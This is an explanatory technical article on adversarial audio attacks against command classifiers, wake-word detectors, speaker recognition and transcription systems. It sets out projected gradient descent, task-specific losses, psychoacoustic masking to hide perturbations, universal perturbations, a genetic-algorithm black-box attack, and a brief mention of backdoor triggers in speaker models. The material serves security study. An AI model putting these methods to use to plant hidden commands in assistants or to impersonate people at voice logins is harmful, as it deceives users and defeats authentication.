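# Adversarial Input to Speech Systems: Command Recognition, Keyword Spotting, Speaker Identification and Transcription

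## The four speech tasks and what counts as an adversarial input

Command recognition identifies which word from a short list a person said, keyword spotting detects whether someone has just spoken a device's name, speaker identification determines whose voice was recorded, and transcription converts whole sentences to text. An adversarial input is sound that someone has deliberately altered so that the system gets the answer wrong, while a human listener hears nothing that explains the error. Computer scientists developed the idea mostly on images, where a change to the pixels that no person would care about can flip the label a neural network assigns. The idea had to be adapted for speech, which passes through more processing before it reaches a neural network. The four tasks also produce quite different outputs, so an attacker must approach each one differently.

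### One request, four tasks

Wake-word detection is the task of continuously deciding whether anyone has spoken a trigger phrase. Before someone says, "Alexa, order more coffee," the smart speaker is already comparing the microphone signal with the sound pattern of "Alexa." It does not store audio or send any to the cloud until it finds a match, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. After a match, the device streams the recording to Amazon's servers, which check for the wake word again with more computing power and end the stream if they do not find it.

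Ordering through Alexa costs money, so a household can restrict purchases to members whose voices Alexa recognises, as Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* explains. Speaker recognition covers both identification (finding which enrolled person is talking) and verification (checking that the speaker is the person claimed). Transcription turns free-form speech into text. Amazon transcribes each request, such as "order more coffee", in order to act on it.

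A lamp in the same kitchen that only has to obey "on" and "off" could use a much smaller model, one that assigns each short clip to one word from a fixed list. This task is called command classification. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) introduced the standard dataset for it, which contains 105,829 recordings of 35 single words, each a second long or less. Warden chose some of the words, such as "stop", "go", "left" and "right", because they would be useful for controlling household devices and robots.

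Companies divide the work differently, and Apple runs its whole trigger system on the device. A low-power detector is always on, and a larger model rechecks anything it flags. On a personal device such as an iPhone, a speaker model then checks whether the owner said the trigger phrase. Further models check the full request for signs that nobody was addressing the device.

Outside the home, speaker recognition serves as a login. Callers to the Australian Taxation Office can enrol a voiceprint by repeating a set sentence three times, then verify it on later calls (Australian Taxation Office, 2026). A voice match alone does not always open the account. Wells Fargo told KQED that it requires other proof of identity alongside the voice check. Transcription has the widest range of uses, since it also produces the text of recorded meetings and of phone calls under surveillance.

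| Task | Output | Typical use | What an attacker might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command classification | One label from a fixed list | Controlling simple devices | "Off" instead of "on" |
| Wake-word detection | Trigger or no trigger, at every moment | Waking an assistant | A false wake, or a device that ignores its owner |
| Speaker recognition | A score for each enrolled or claimed identity | Voice login, personal settings | Acceptance as someone else, or escape from recognition |
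| Transcription | Text of any length | Assistant requests, calls, meetings | A chosen sentence, or useless text |

Papers use "keyword spotting" for two different tasks. Warden offers Speech Commands as data for "keyword spotting", and *Honk* (2017) uses the same term for a program that sorts one-second clips into twelve labels. But López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, define it as finding keywords in audio streams, while noting that many works classify separate segments long enough to hold a whole word. The difference matters for attacks because a test clip begins and ends where the experimenter chose and nearly always contains a word, while a deployed detector's input, as Warden points out, is mostly silence, background noise and speech unrelated to the device. Below, "command classification" means labelling a finished clip and "wake-word detection"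 means monitoring a stream, whichever term a paper uses.

### From the microphone to the features

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) begins with how sound reaches the microphone. Sound weakens with distance, bounces off walls and furniture, and mixes with other noise, so the signal that reaches the microphone differs from the original. The microphone converts this signal into a voltage, filters and amplifiers clean it up, and a converter samples it at regular intervals. At 16,000 samples a second, the rate of the Speech Commands clips, a second of speech becomes a list x of 16,000 numbers. The perturbation δ is another list of the same length, and the altered sound is x + δ.

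The processing that follows is much the same for all four tasks. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, describe a typical version. Software picks out the stretches that contain speech and removes high frequencies with a low-pass filter. It then cuts the signal into short overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, which is 320 samples at the rate above. Within so short a time the sound hardly changes, and a Fourier transform can break it into its frequencies:

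X_k = Σ x_n · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

Here N is the number of samples in the frame, and the magnitude |X_k| measures how strongly the k-th frequency is present. With 320 samples, neighbouring frequencies are 50 Hz apart. The usual features keep these magnitudes and drop the phase (where in its cycle each frequency starts), which human hearing is less sensitive to.

The next step regroups the frequencies to resemble human hearing, which separates low pitches more finely than high ones. The common formula for this mel scale is

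mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

with f in hertz. Going from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, whereas going from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz covers about 24. A bank of filters spaced along this scale adds up the energy in each band, and a logarithm compresses the totals, since perceived loudness also grows much more slowly than intensity. The keyword systems that López-Espejo and colleagues reviewed used between 20 and 128 bands. With 40 bands, a frame's 320 samples shrink to 40 numbers.

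Many systems add a discrete cosine transform, which makes the numbers nearly uncorrelated and produces the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) used throughout the older attack papers. Earlier statistical models needed this step, but neural networks don't, and Chen and colleagues describe the plain filter-bank version as becoming dominant. Some designs replace the fixed steps with convolutional layers.

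These preprocessing steps discard information before any neural network is involved, so many different waveforms produce the same or nearly the same features. An attacker can exploit this to make a sound that is unintelligible to people but resembles a spoken command to the model.

### Where the tasks part

A command classifier takes the features of a whole clip and returns a probability for each label, and the label with the highest probability is the answer. The Speech Commands task usually has twelve labels: ten command words, one label for any other word and one for silence.

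A wake-word detector has to make that sort of judgement on successive windows of sound, and simply taking the top label for each window works badly. According to López-Espejo and colleagues, one spoken keyword can trigger two detections if the windows overlap, while a keyword that straddles the boundary between non-overlapping windows may score too low in both. Detectors therefore combine the probabilities over time before they trigger. Apple's always-on stage, for instance, spreads each frame's probability over 23 states, 21 for parts of the seven speech sounds in its trigger phrases and the others for silence and background. It then merges many frames into one detection score.

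Speaker models compress an utterance of any duration into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. At enrolment the system stores a reference embedding p for each person. When new speech arrives it computes an embedding e and measures the angle between the two:

score = (e · p) / (‖e‖ ‖p‖)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Verification accepts the claimed identity if the score clears a threshold. *DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes closed-set identification, which always names one of the enrolled people, from open-set identification, which can also reject a stranger. An attacker facing a closed-set system only has to outscore the other enrolled voices, because there is no threshold to clear. In all these cases the pipeline stops at the scores.

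A transcription system outputs a sequence of characters or words. In the design that Abdullah and colleagues describe, the network gives every character a probability in each frame of audio. Picking the most likely character in each frame does not reliably produce words. For a recording of "lock", it may produce a string such as "llo-ockk" or "ll-ok-kk", with letters repeated according to how slowly the person spoke. A decoding stage then produces the text, commonly using beam search, which follows several candidate sequences at once and compares their probabilities. It may also use a language model to estimate which words plausibly follow each other. Other transcribers, including OpenAI's Whisper, generate the text one word or word-piece at a time. In both designs, an attacker who wants a particular sentence has to control a whole sequence of outputs, whereas an attack on a command classifier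 only has to change one label.

### What makes an input adversarial

Suppose the complete system f should produce the output y for an original recording x. An untargeted attack succeeds if adding a change δ to the recording makes f(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack needs f(x + δ) = t, where t is an output the attacker chose in advance. In both cases, a listener must not notice that the sound has been altered. No formula captures this condition exactly, so in practice attackers limit the size of δ while minimising a loss function, which measures how far the system still is from the output they want.

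Abdullah and colleagues sort attack sounds by what a person notices. "Clean" attacks hide a faint perturbation in speech or music that sounds normal. "Noise" attacks distort a command until people mistake it for static. "Inaudible" attacks use frequencies beyond human hearing, such as ultrasound. Noise attacks belong in this list even though everyone in the room can hear them, because people who hear a burst of static won't know from the sound why the phone has just placed a call.

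Ordinary noise also causes errors in speech systems, but it isn't adversarial because nobody chose it with a model in mind. A useful control is to add random noise with the same energy as the computed perturbation. If the random noise does as much damage, computing the perturbation gave the attacker no advantage. Natural confusions aren't adversarial either, because nobody altered the sound to cause them. For example, Amazon uses the term "false wake" for a device that responds to the name "Alex", or to someone saying "Alexa" on television.

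Replayed recordings and cloned voices are a different threat from adversarial perturbations. A good clone of a customer's voice would fool both a bank clerk and a speaker model, so the person and the machine reach the same conclusion. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) also separates spoofed speech from adversarial perturbation. The distinction matters because news about voice fraud is mostly about clones. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes criminals taking over accounts with synthetic voices, and American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that banks are rethinking how much they can rely on biometric checks. These reports give good reasons to distrust voice as a password, but they are not evidence that perturbations work.

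An adversarial input changes only the sound that a trained model receives. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead adds examples to the training data so that the model later misbehaves, for example whenever a particular trigger sound occurs. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on speech systems. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) has since studied natural-sounding triggers planted in a speaker identification model and extended the attack to speaker verification.

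### The attacker's goal, knowledge and route

A report of a successful attack means little without the conditions, and the survey by Abdullah and colleagues provides a way to describe them. The first is the attacker's goal. For a recording of the word "lock", an untargeted attacker succeeds with any other transcript, while a targeted attacker needs a specific one, such as "open". Targets also vary in difficulty. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that "clock" may be easier to reach from "lock" than "open" is. Attacks differ in scale too, with some altering a single speech sound and others a whole sentence. A universal perturbation is one fixed δ meant to work on any speech, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one each time.

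Attackers differ in how much they know about the target system. The survey divides a system into its task and training data, preprocessing, feature extraction, neural network and decoder. A white-box attacker knows all of these, as with an open-source model. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, and a black-box attacker knows only the task, for example that the system transcribes English. The survey adds "no-box" for an attacker who lacks even that, such as a caller who knows only that a surveillance system will transcribe the call. Many papers do not separate black-box from no-box, and "black-box" below covers both.

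Attackers without inside knowledge of a system can still learn from its answers if they can send it sound. A single label ("lock") reveals less than a list of probabilities ("lock" 90%, "look" 7%, and so on), and each query may cost money or attract attention. Attackers can instead compute the sound on a surrogate, a model of their own, and hope that it also fools the real system. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to get around it.

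The route is how the sound reaches the system. Delivering it as an uncompressed audio file is easiest, because every sample arrives intact. Delivering it as an MP3 is intermediate in difficulty. Playing it through a loudspeaker exposes it to echoes, background noise and imperfect equipment, and a telephone line adds compression, lost packets and static. For attacks through the air, the survey also calls for details of the distance, the acoustic surroundings and the range of equipment the attacker tried.

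The survey also classed attacks by mechanism. Direct optimisation uses the model's gradients, which measure how each sample of the sound affects the output. Indirect optimisation estimates those gradients from repeated queries. Signal-processing attacks target the feature extraction and need little knowledge of the network. A miscellaneous class includes attacks on the microphone hardware.

Of the eighteen attacks in the survey's table, seventeen were targeted and nine needed white-box access. The table records only two of those nine as having worked over the air. The only attack that had worked over a telephone line was the untargeted one. These counts describe 2020, but *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still sorts audio attacks into white-box and black-box, digital and physical.

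### Counting errors

For command classification, success is simple to count. It is the share of attempts that produce a wrong label, or the chosen label if the attack is targeted. Transcription needs a finer measure, and the usual one is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the transcript reads "turn on the kitchen light", one word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. Transcribing "stop" as "stop the car" adds two words to the one spoken, so the rate is 200%.

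The kitchen example also shows the measure's weakness, since an error rate of only 20% reverses the command's meaning. A success threshold can miss such a change. Sun and colleagues count a transcription attack as successful when the character error rate, the same calculation done on letters, reaches at least 50%. Changing "off" to "on" in that sentence alters about 8% of the characters, so it would count as a failure. Conversely, an untargeted attack can score perfectly by producing gibberish that no assistant would act on. A targeted attack is normally held to a stricter test, in which the transcription must match the chosen sentence exactly.

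Verification systems make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine speakers it rejects. A system that accepts 10 of 1,000 recordings of strangers has a false acceptance rate of 1%. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but rejects more genuine speakers. An attacker who impersonates someone tries to raise false acceptance, while one who wants to avoid recognition tries to raise false rejection. Either result has to be compared with the rate without an attack, because getting 3% of strangers accepted is a small effect if the system already accepts 2%.

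Wake-word detectors have two corresponding error rates, one for false alarms and one for misses. In a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple warns against confusing these with the error rates for speaker recognition. If the system accepts an impostor's "Hey Siri", speaker recognition has failed, even if the phrase detector worked perfectly.

### How loud the perturbation is

Most papers report the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation on a logarithmic scale:

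SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σ x_n² / Σ δ_n²) decibels

At 20 dB, the speech has 10² = 100 times the energy of the perturbation. At 27 dB, it has 10^2.7, or about 501, times the energy. At 0 dB the two energies are equal, and below that the perturbation has more. At −7 dB, for example, the ratio is 10^−0.7, or about 0.2, so the perturbation has about five times the energy of the speech. Energy grows with the square of the amplitude, so a perturbation at 20 dB still has a tenth of the speech's amplitude.

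Some papers that advertise stealth report negative values. Sun and colleagues claim "superior imperceptibility" for a universal perturbation that averages −6.96 dB. It is quieter than the two earlier transcription attacks they compare it with, which measured −10.22 and −21.83 dB. But it still has about five times the energy of the speech, and software that predicts listeners' ratings scored the perturbed speech 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, so "imperceptible" is inaccurate.

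A high ratio does not guarantee that a perturbation will go unnoticed, either. Chen and colleagues caution that the ratio measures how much the signal changed, not what a person perceives. In a one-second clip at 20 dB, a perturbation spread evenly may pass for faint hiss. If the same energy is concentrated in 10 milliseconds, the perturbation is briefly as strong as the speech is on average, and a listener may well hear a click. Loud sounds can also mask quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so two perturbations of equal energy may differ greatly in how noticeable they are. Listening studies are a better test, though Abdullah and colleagues found that they had not accounted for everything that affects the answers, including the listeners' age, first language and audio equipment.

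## How an adversarial sound is computed, and why the difficulty depends on the task

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters until a loss falls on a fixed set of recordings. An attacker turns this around, keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the recording. For a targeted attack with chosen output t, Abdullah and colleagues write the problem as

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + c · ‖δ‖

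The first term is the loss, and the second is a penalty on the size of the perturbation, weighted by the constant c. Many attackers replace the penalty with a hard limit, |δ_n| ≤ ε for every sample n. In an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces t with the correct output y and maximises the loss.

In these formulas, f(x + δ) stands for the scores the network produces before the system picks an answer. The formulas use the scores because the answer stays the same under nearly every small change and then switches abruptly, so it can't show which change would help.

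### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for solving the problem with a hard limit is projected gradient descent:

1. Start with δ = 0, or with small random values inside the limit.
2. Run x + δ through the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every sample the rate at which the loss would change if that sample rose slightly.
4. Move every sample by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
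5. Set any sample that has passed the limit back to ε or −ε. This is the projection.
6. Repeat until the model gives the chosen output or the attacker runs out of patience.

Steps 3 to 5 fit on one line:

δ ← clip_ε(δ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), t)))

Suppose full volume is 1, each sample can change by at most 0.001, and the step size is 0.0002. If a sample's gradient stays positive, the change to that sample is −0.0002 after one step, −0.0004 after two, and −0.001 after five. A sixth step would take it to −0.0012, so clipping returns it to −0.001. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the next step moves the sample in the opposite direction, a correction that a single large step could not make. The formula ignores the size of each gradient because the limit applies to each sample separately, so even a sample with a weak effect should move as far as it can.

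To compute changes to the waveform, an attacker has to carry the gradient back through the feature extraction. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, worked out the derivatives of the framing, Fourier transform, magnitude and logarithm, and treated these stages as extra layers at the front of the network. The decoder is harder to include because beam search has no usable gradient, so attackers generally compute the loss from the probabilities that enter the decoder and hope that the decoded text changes accordingly.

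Gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked how often this happens on image classifiers by running the method from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The resulting perturbations were far apart, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. Restarting many times is therefore unlikely to find a much better attack by the same method, at least on those networks. A failed search still doesn't prove that no damaging perturbation exists. Attackers who cannot compute gradients have to use trial and error, for example with a genetic algorithm.

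### A linear example

A model much simpler than a neural network shows why tiny changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the 16,000 samples in a one-second clip by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each sample by at most 0.001.

The attacker raises every sample with a positive weight and lowers every sample with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the score, and all the changes push the same way:

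16,000 × 0.00001 = 0.16

If the attacker picks the directions by coin toss instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of a sum of n random signs is √n, so the score moves by about

√16,000 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0013

The aligned changes turn a clip that originally scored −0.1 into a "yes", while random changes barely alter its score. Random noise would need about 126 times the amplitude (42 dB louder) to have the same effect.

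This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. As evidence, they altered images of handwritten digits with a single step along the sign of the gradient. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of 0.25, this produced error rates of 99.9% in a shallow classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

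Later measurements count against the strong form of the linear explanation. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed the exact boundaries between the linear pieces of piecewise-linear image networks. They found many pieces between an image and its one-step adversarial version, whereas both would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation were right. Using the gradient at the original image to approximate the gradients along the way also gave an average error above 250%.

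Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, an open transcription system, and found that one gradient step was not enough to make it produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off well short of the target. A single step could still make the transcript wrong, which is an easier goal than producing a particular sentence.

The example does explain why coordinated changes work better than random ones, even if the network isn't linear over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent computes a new gradient after each small step, so each gradient only needs to be informative over that step.

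The example also exaggerates the effect of input length, because it keeps the weights at 0.01 however many samples there are. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard image networks before training, the combined size of the gradients grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. At that rate, four times as many samples would double the attacker's effect instead of quadrupling it. The advantage over random noise is √n either way, since smaller weights reduce the noise's effect by the same factor.

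### A loss for each task

For a command classifier the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of one label:

L = −log p_t

The loss for the target "off" is 3.9 if the model gives "off" a probability of 0.02, and 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. An untargeted attacker instead computes the loss for the correct word and increases it, regardless of which other word becomes more likely. Deng, Ye and colleagues define this untargeted loss in *Time Shuffle*, along with the corresponding losses for speaker verification and transcription.

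A wake-word detector needs a different objective, because it compares a score s_k with a threshold T at every moment k. To cause a false wake, an attacker can minimise

L = max(0, T − max_k s_k)

which reaches zero as soon as the score touches the threshold once. To stop the device from responding to its owner, the attacker has to keep s_k below T at every moment while the owner says the phrase. One high score is enough for the first goal, and one high score ruins the second.

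For speaker recognition the loss depends on the angle between embeddings. Writing e(x) for the embedding of a recording, Deng and colleagues have an attacker who wants to avoid recognition maximise

L = 1 − cos(e(x + δ), e(x))

Plain gradient descent on this loss cannot start from δ = 0, because the two embeddings coincide there, the cosine is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. The attacker can avoid this by starting from a random δ or by taking the reference embedding from another recording of the same person. For impersonation, the attacker minimises 1 − cos(e(x + δ), p), where p is the victim's reference embedding, until the score exceeds the threshold. If the system picks one of several enrolled speakers, the attacker can use cross-entropy over the speakers, as for words.

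A transcription attack uses a sequence loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the entire target text. For DeepSpeech, connectionist temporal classification computes that probability by summing over every way of spreading the characters across the audio frames. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) needed only ordinary cross-entropy to attack Lingvo, which generates text in sequence.

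A loss designed for training can add distortion that an attack doesn't need. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the system already produces "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but the sequence loss can still be reduced by making the "A" more like an "A". They replaced it with a loss that falls to zero for each character once that character is the most likely, and they weighted difficult characters more heavily. This lowered the average perturbation from −31 to −38 dB. These figures compare the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the speech, so, unlike with a signal-to-noise ratio, a more negative value means a quieter perturbation. At −31 dB the perturbation's peak is about a thirty-fifth of the speech's. However, the new perturbations were only sure to work when the decoder took the most likely character in each frame.

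### How many outputs there are

DeepSpeech chooses one of 28 symbols in every frame: 26 letters, a space and a blank that the decoder deletes. There are 27^n possible texts of n characters, or about 28^n if the blank is counted. "Turn off the light" has 18 characters, so it is one of 27^18, or about 6 × 10^25, possible texts of that length. The other tasks have far fewer outputs. The speaker count below comes from the model tested in *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020).

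| Task | Possible outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detection, at one moment | 2 | 1 |
| Command classification with ten words | 10 | 9 |
| Identification among 109 speakers | 109 | 108 |
| Transcription, 18 characters | about 6 × 10^25 | all but one |

When a system has only two possible outputs, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong answer. The difference between them grows with the number of possible outputs. In transcription, an untargeted attack can succeed by changing "sentence" to "sentense", which Carlini and Wagner point out does an attacker little good. Tests of such attacks therefore need a threshold for success, such as a minimum character error rate.

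Speaker verification also has two outputs, accept and reject, but rejection is easier to cause. If the threshold is a cosine of 0.5, the system accepts any embedding within 60 degrees of the reference. An attacker can leave that cone in any direction to be rejected, but has to enter it to be accepted. In a space of 200 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.07 either side of zero. Embeddings of real voices are not randomly distributed, but an impersonator still has to move towards one particular region.

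The number of possible outputs is a poor measure of difficulty for an attacker with gradients, who doesn't have to search through them. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target phrase required roughly 0.1 dB more distortion. Twenty extra characters multiply the number of possible texts by more than 10^28 but, at that rate, add only 2 dB, raising the perturbation's amplitude by about a quarter. Difficulty also depends on the target's content. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing took a perturbation below −45 dB, quieter than the average for a chosen phrase even with the improved loss. Suppressing sounds seems to be easier than creating them, which would also explain why Carlini and Wagner found longer recordings easier to turn into a given phrase.

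The number of possible outputs matters more when the attacker has no gradients. An attacker who guesses at changes to the audio will sometimes get the desired label from a ten-word classifier by luck, but won't get a whole chosen sentence from a transcription system that way.

### Limits on what a listener hears

The cap ε is mathematically convenient but badly suited to human hearing, because it permits the same change in a silent pause as in a loud vowel. A steady hiss at the cap can be obvious in the pause, while the vowel could hide a much stronger sound than the cap allows. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, add that hearing responds to energy rather than the size of individual samples, and they limit the signal-to-noise ratio instead.

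Peak measurements can make a perturbation seem quieter than it is for the same reason. Speech reaches its peak only occasionally, but a perturbation built from signs may stay at its maximum amplitude throughout. If such a perturbation measures −31 dB relative to the speech's peak, and the typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of the speech is a tenth of its peak, the signal-to-noise ratio is only about 11 dB.

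Psychoacoustic masking, the hiding of quiet sounds by louder ones, provides a limit that varies with the sound. MP3 compression uses the same effect to discard sounds that listeners are unlikely to hear. Schönherr and colleagues give the example of a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, which raises the level at which other sounds become audible, most of all near 1,000 Hz. Loud sounds also hide quieter ones shortly before and after them. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), a method for protecting recordings against voice cloning, distinguishes this temporal masking from frequency masking and uses only frequency masking.

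Qin and colleagues calculate the limit from the original recording. They cut it into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and measure the power at each frequency. Peaks that stand out from their neighbours and exceed the quietest audible level count as maskers. Each masker raises the hearing threshold around it along a sloping curve, and the curves combine into a threshold θ_x(k) for every frequency k in every window. If p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation there, the penalty is

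L_mask = average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0)

If the threshold is 30 dB, a perturbation at 25 dB gets no penalty and one at 34 dB gets a penalty of 4. The attacker multiplies this penalty by a weight and adds it to the loss for the target sentence.

Minimising both terms from the beginning worked poorly, so Qin and colleagues split the optimisation into two stages. They first found a small perturbation that produced the target sentence under an ordinary cap. They then removed the cap and used the masking penalty to move the perturbation's energy to places where the speech covered it. Every twentieth step they increased the weight on the penalty if the attack still worked, and every fiftieth step they reduced the weight if the attack failed.

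Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 of the resulting recordings as exactly the chosen sentence when given them as files. In a listening test, people reported some noise in 19% of clean recordings, 23% of the masked ones and 66% of recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method. "Imperceptible" is a fair description only when listeners don't also have the original. When told that one of two recordings was a modified version of the other, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

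Attacks succeed less often when the thresholds are enforced strictly. Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a widely used transcription toolkit, and allowed the perturbation to exceed the thresholds by a chosen tolerance. They measured word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. For speech, after 500 steps, the rate was 2% with no thresholds, 16% with a tolerance of 30 dB and 93% with a tolerance of 10 dB. With no tolerance it was 138%, although some individual attacks still worked. Their measure of audible noise, the average amount by which the perturbation exceeded the thresholds, fell from 10.1 to 3.1 dB over the same range. Music hid perturbations better than speech did.

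An attack described as psychoacoustically hidden may still let the perturbation exceed the masking threshold by some tolerance, which readers can easily overlook. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) combines projected gradient descent with masking thresholds and a limit on total energy, and uses tolerances from 0 to 40 dB. At 40 dB, a perturbation may have 10,000 times the power that is inaudible under the masking model. The thresholds themselves come from a model of hearing. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes sound below them as imperceptible "in principle", and a calculation can establish little more than that without listening tests.

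### One perturbation for any speech

All these methods compute a new δ for each recording. In the linear example, the best change to each sample depends on the sign of its weight and not on the recording, so the same δ would serve as a universal perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so experiments are needed to find out whether one perturbation can work for many recordings.

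In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues looked for a single δ, within a cap on its size, that changed at least half the characters in DeepSpeech's transcripts of most recordings. Their algorithm goes through a set of training recordings one at a time. If the current δ already garbles a recording's transcript, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds a small addition that garbles this transcript too, adds it to δ and limits the total to the cap. It cycles through the set until the success rate on separate validation recordings is high enough.

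With 5,000 training clips they obtained a perturbation lasting about nine seconds, which they cut or padded with silence to fit each recording. It succeeded on 89% of clips not used in training, at an average of −32 dB by the peak measure. A quieter version at −42 dB succeeded on 56%. Random noise with the same peak was far less effective, so the perturbation's effect depended on weaknesses that many recordings share.

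Neekhara and colleagues aimed only to make the transcription wrong. A universal perturbation can also be targeted, so that any speech is transcribed as one chosen phrase. Sun and colleagues use a single perturbation to attack both transcription and speaker recognition. The usual motive for universal perturbations is speed, because adding a stored perturbation takes almost no computation. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour on one graphics card to compute the perturbation for a single recording, or a few minutes per recording when they processed ten together.

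### How much of the speech the attacker knows

Xie and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the speech when computing δ. This is separate from what the attacker knows about the model. For example, an attacker may have every parameter of a transcription system without knowing what the next caller will say.

An attacker with perfect information has the whole utterance and can tailor the perturbation δ to it, for example with projected gradient descent. Xie and colleagues call such attacks retroactive because the speech is over before the computation finishes. This delay is an obstacle to disrupting someone else's live speech. It doesn't hinder attackers who supply the recording themselves, such as a song with a hidden command, because they have the whole sound in advance.

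In the hidden-information setting, the attacker knows nothing about the particular utterance. Universal perturbations fall into this setting. They have to work on average and cannot exploit a weakness specific to one sentence.

Live speech falls between the two. The attacker hears the beginning of an utterance, takes some time to compute a perturbation, and then plays it over what follows. For instance, the attacker might listen for two seconds, compute for half a second and cover the next three. The attacker's own microphone also picks up the perturbation, so Xie and colleagues assume that no clean sound is available once it starts playing. The attacker may still use anything inferred from the speech already heard, including guesses at the coming words. Xie and colleagues use a language model to make these guesses.

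In three of the twelve settings that Xie and colleagues tested, their universal perturbation caused more transcription errors than projected gradient descent with the full recording, under the same limit on energy. An attacker who knows the whole utterance could also use the universal perturbation, so the best perturbation tailored to that utterance must do at least as well. Projected gradient descent therefore did not find the best perturbation in those settings, and its results are not an upper limit on what an attacker with full information could do.

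## Command classifiers with a fixed list of words

A command classifier takes one short clip and gives one answer, which makes it the simplest of the four systems to attack and test. Most of the attacks below target the same small network, an example that comes with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Vadillo and Santana (2019) describe its layers in *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification*.

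The network starts from the MFCCs of successive frames, which form a grid with time along one side and the coefficients along the other. Two convolutional layers slide small filters across this grid. Each filter gives a high value wherever the grid contains a particular pattern, perhaps the hiss at the start of "stop", and the same filter can find that pattern anywhere in the clip. A further layer weighs the filter outputs and produces a score z_i for each label, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

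p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose there are only three labels, and a clip scores 4 for "yes", 2 for "no" and 1 for "stop". The probabilities are then 84%, 11% and 4%. Lowering the score for "yes" by 1.1 and raising the score for "no" by the same amount changes the answer to "no".

### The Speech Commands recordings

Warden collected the recordings through a web page that showed 2,618 volunteers one word at a time and recorded 1.5 seconds through their own phone or laptop microphone. A program kept the loudest second of each recording, which usually put the word near the middle. Paid workers then typed the word they heard, and Warden dropped any clip where it didn't match the word the volunteer had been shown.

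The standard test has equal numbers of clips for all twelve labels, so random guessing scores about 8.3%. Warden's baseline, the TensorFlow example network, scored 88.2%, so it mislabelled nearly one clip in eight with no attacker involved. It did much worse on a continuous stream of sound, detecting only 49% of the words.

### The first attack, without gradients

In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked this network when the dataset's first version had about 65,000 recordings. They believed that the feature extraction ruled out the gradient methods that worked on images, because they considered the spectrogram and MFCC stages not differentiable. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, needs the derivative of every stage between the output and the input. In training, the gradient can stop at the MFCCs, which are the network's input, but an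 attacker has to carry it back to the waveform.

They used a genetic algorithm instead, which needs only the probabilities that the classifier returns:

1. Make many copies of the clip, each with random noise in a random subset of its samples.
2. Run every copy through the classifier and record the probability of the target word.
3. Stop if the best copy already gets the target label.
4. Otherwise pick pairs of copies, favouring those with higher probabilities, and mix the two copies in each pair into a new one.
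5. Occasionally add a little more random noise to the new copies, and return to step 2.

The attacker doesn't need to know why a random change helps. A change that helps slightly tends to survive into the next round, where it can combine with others.

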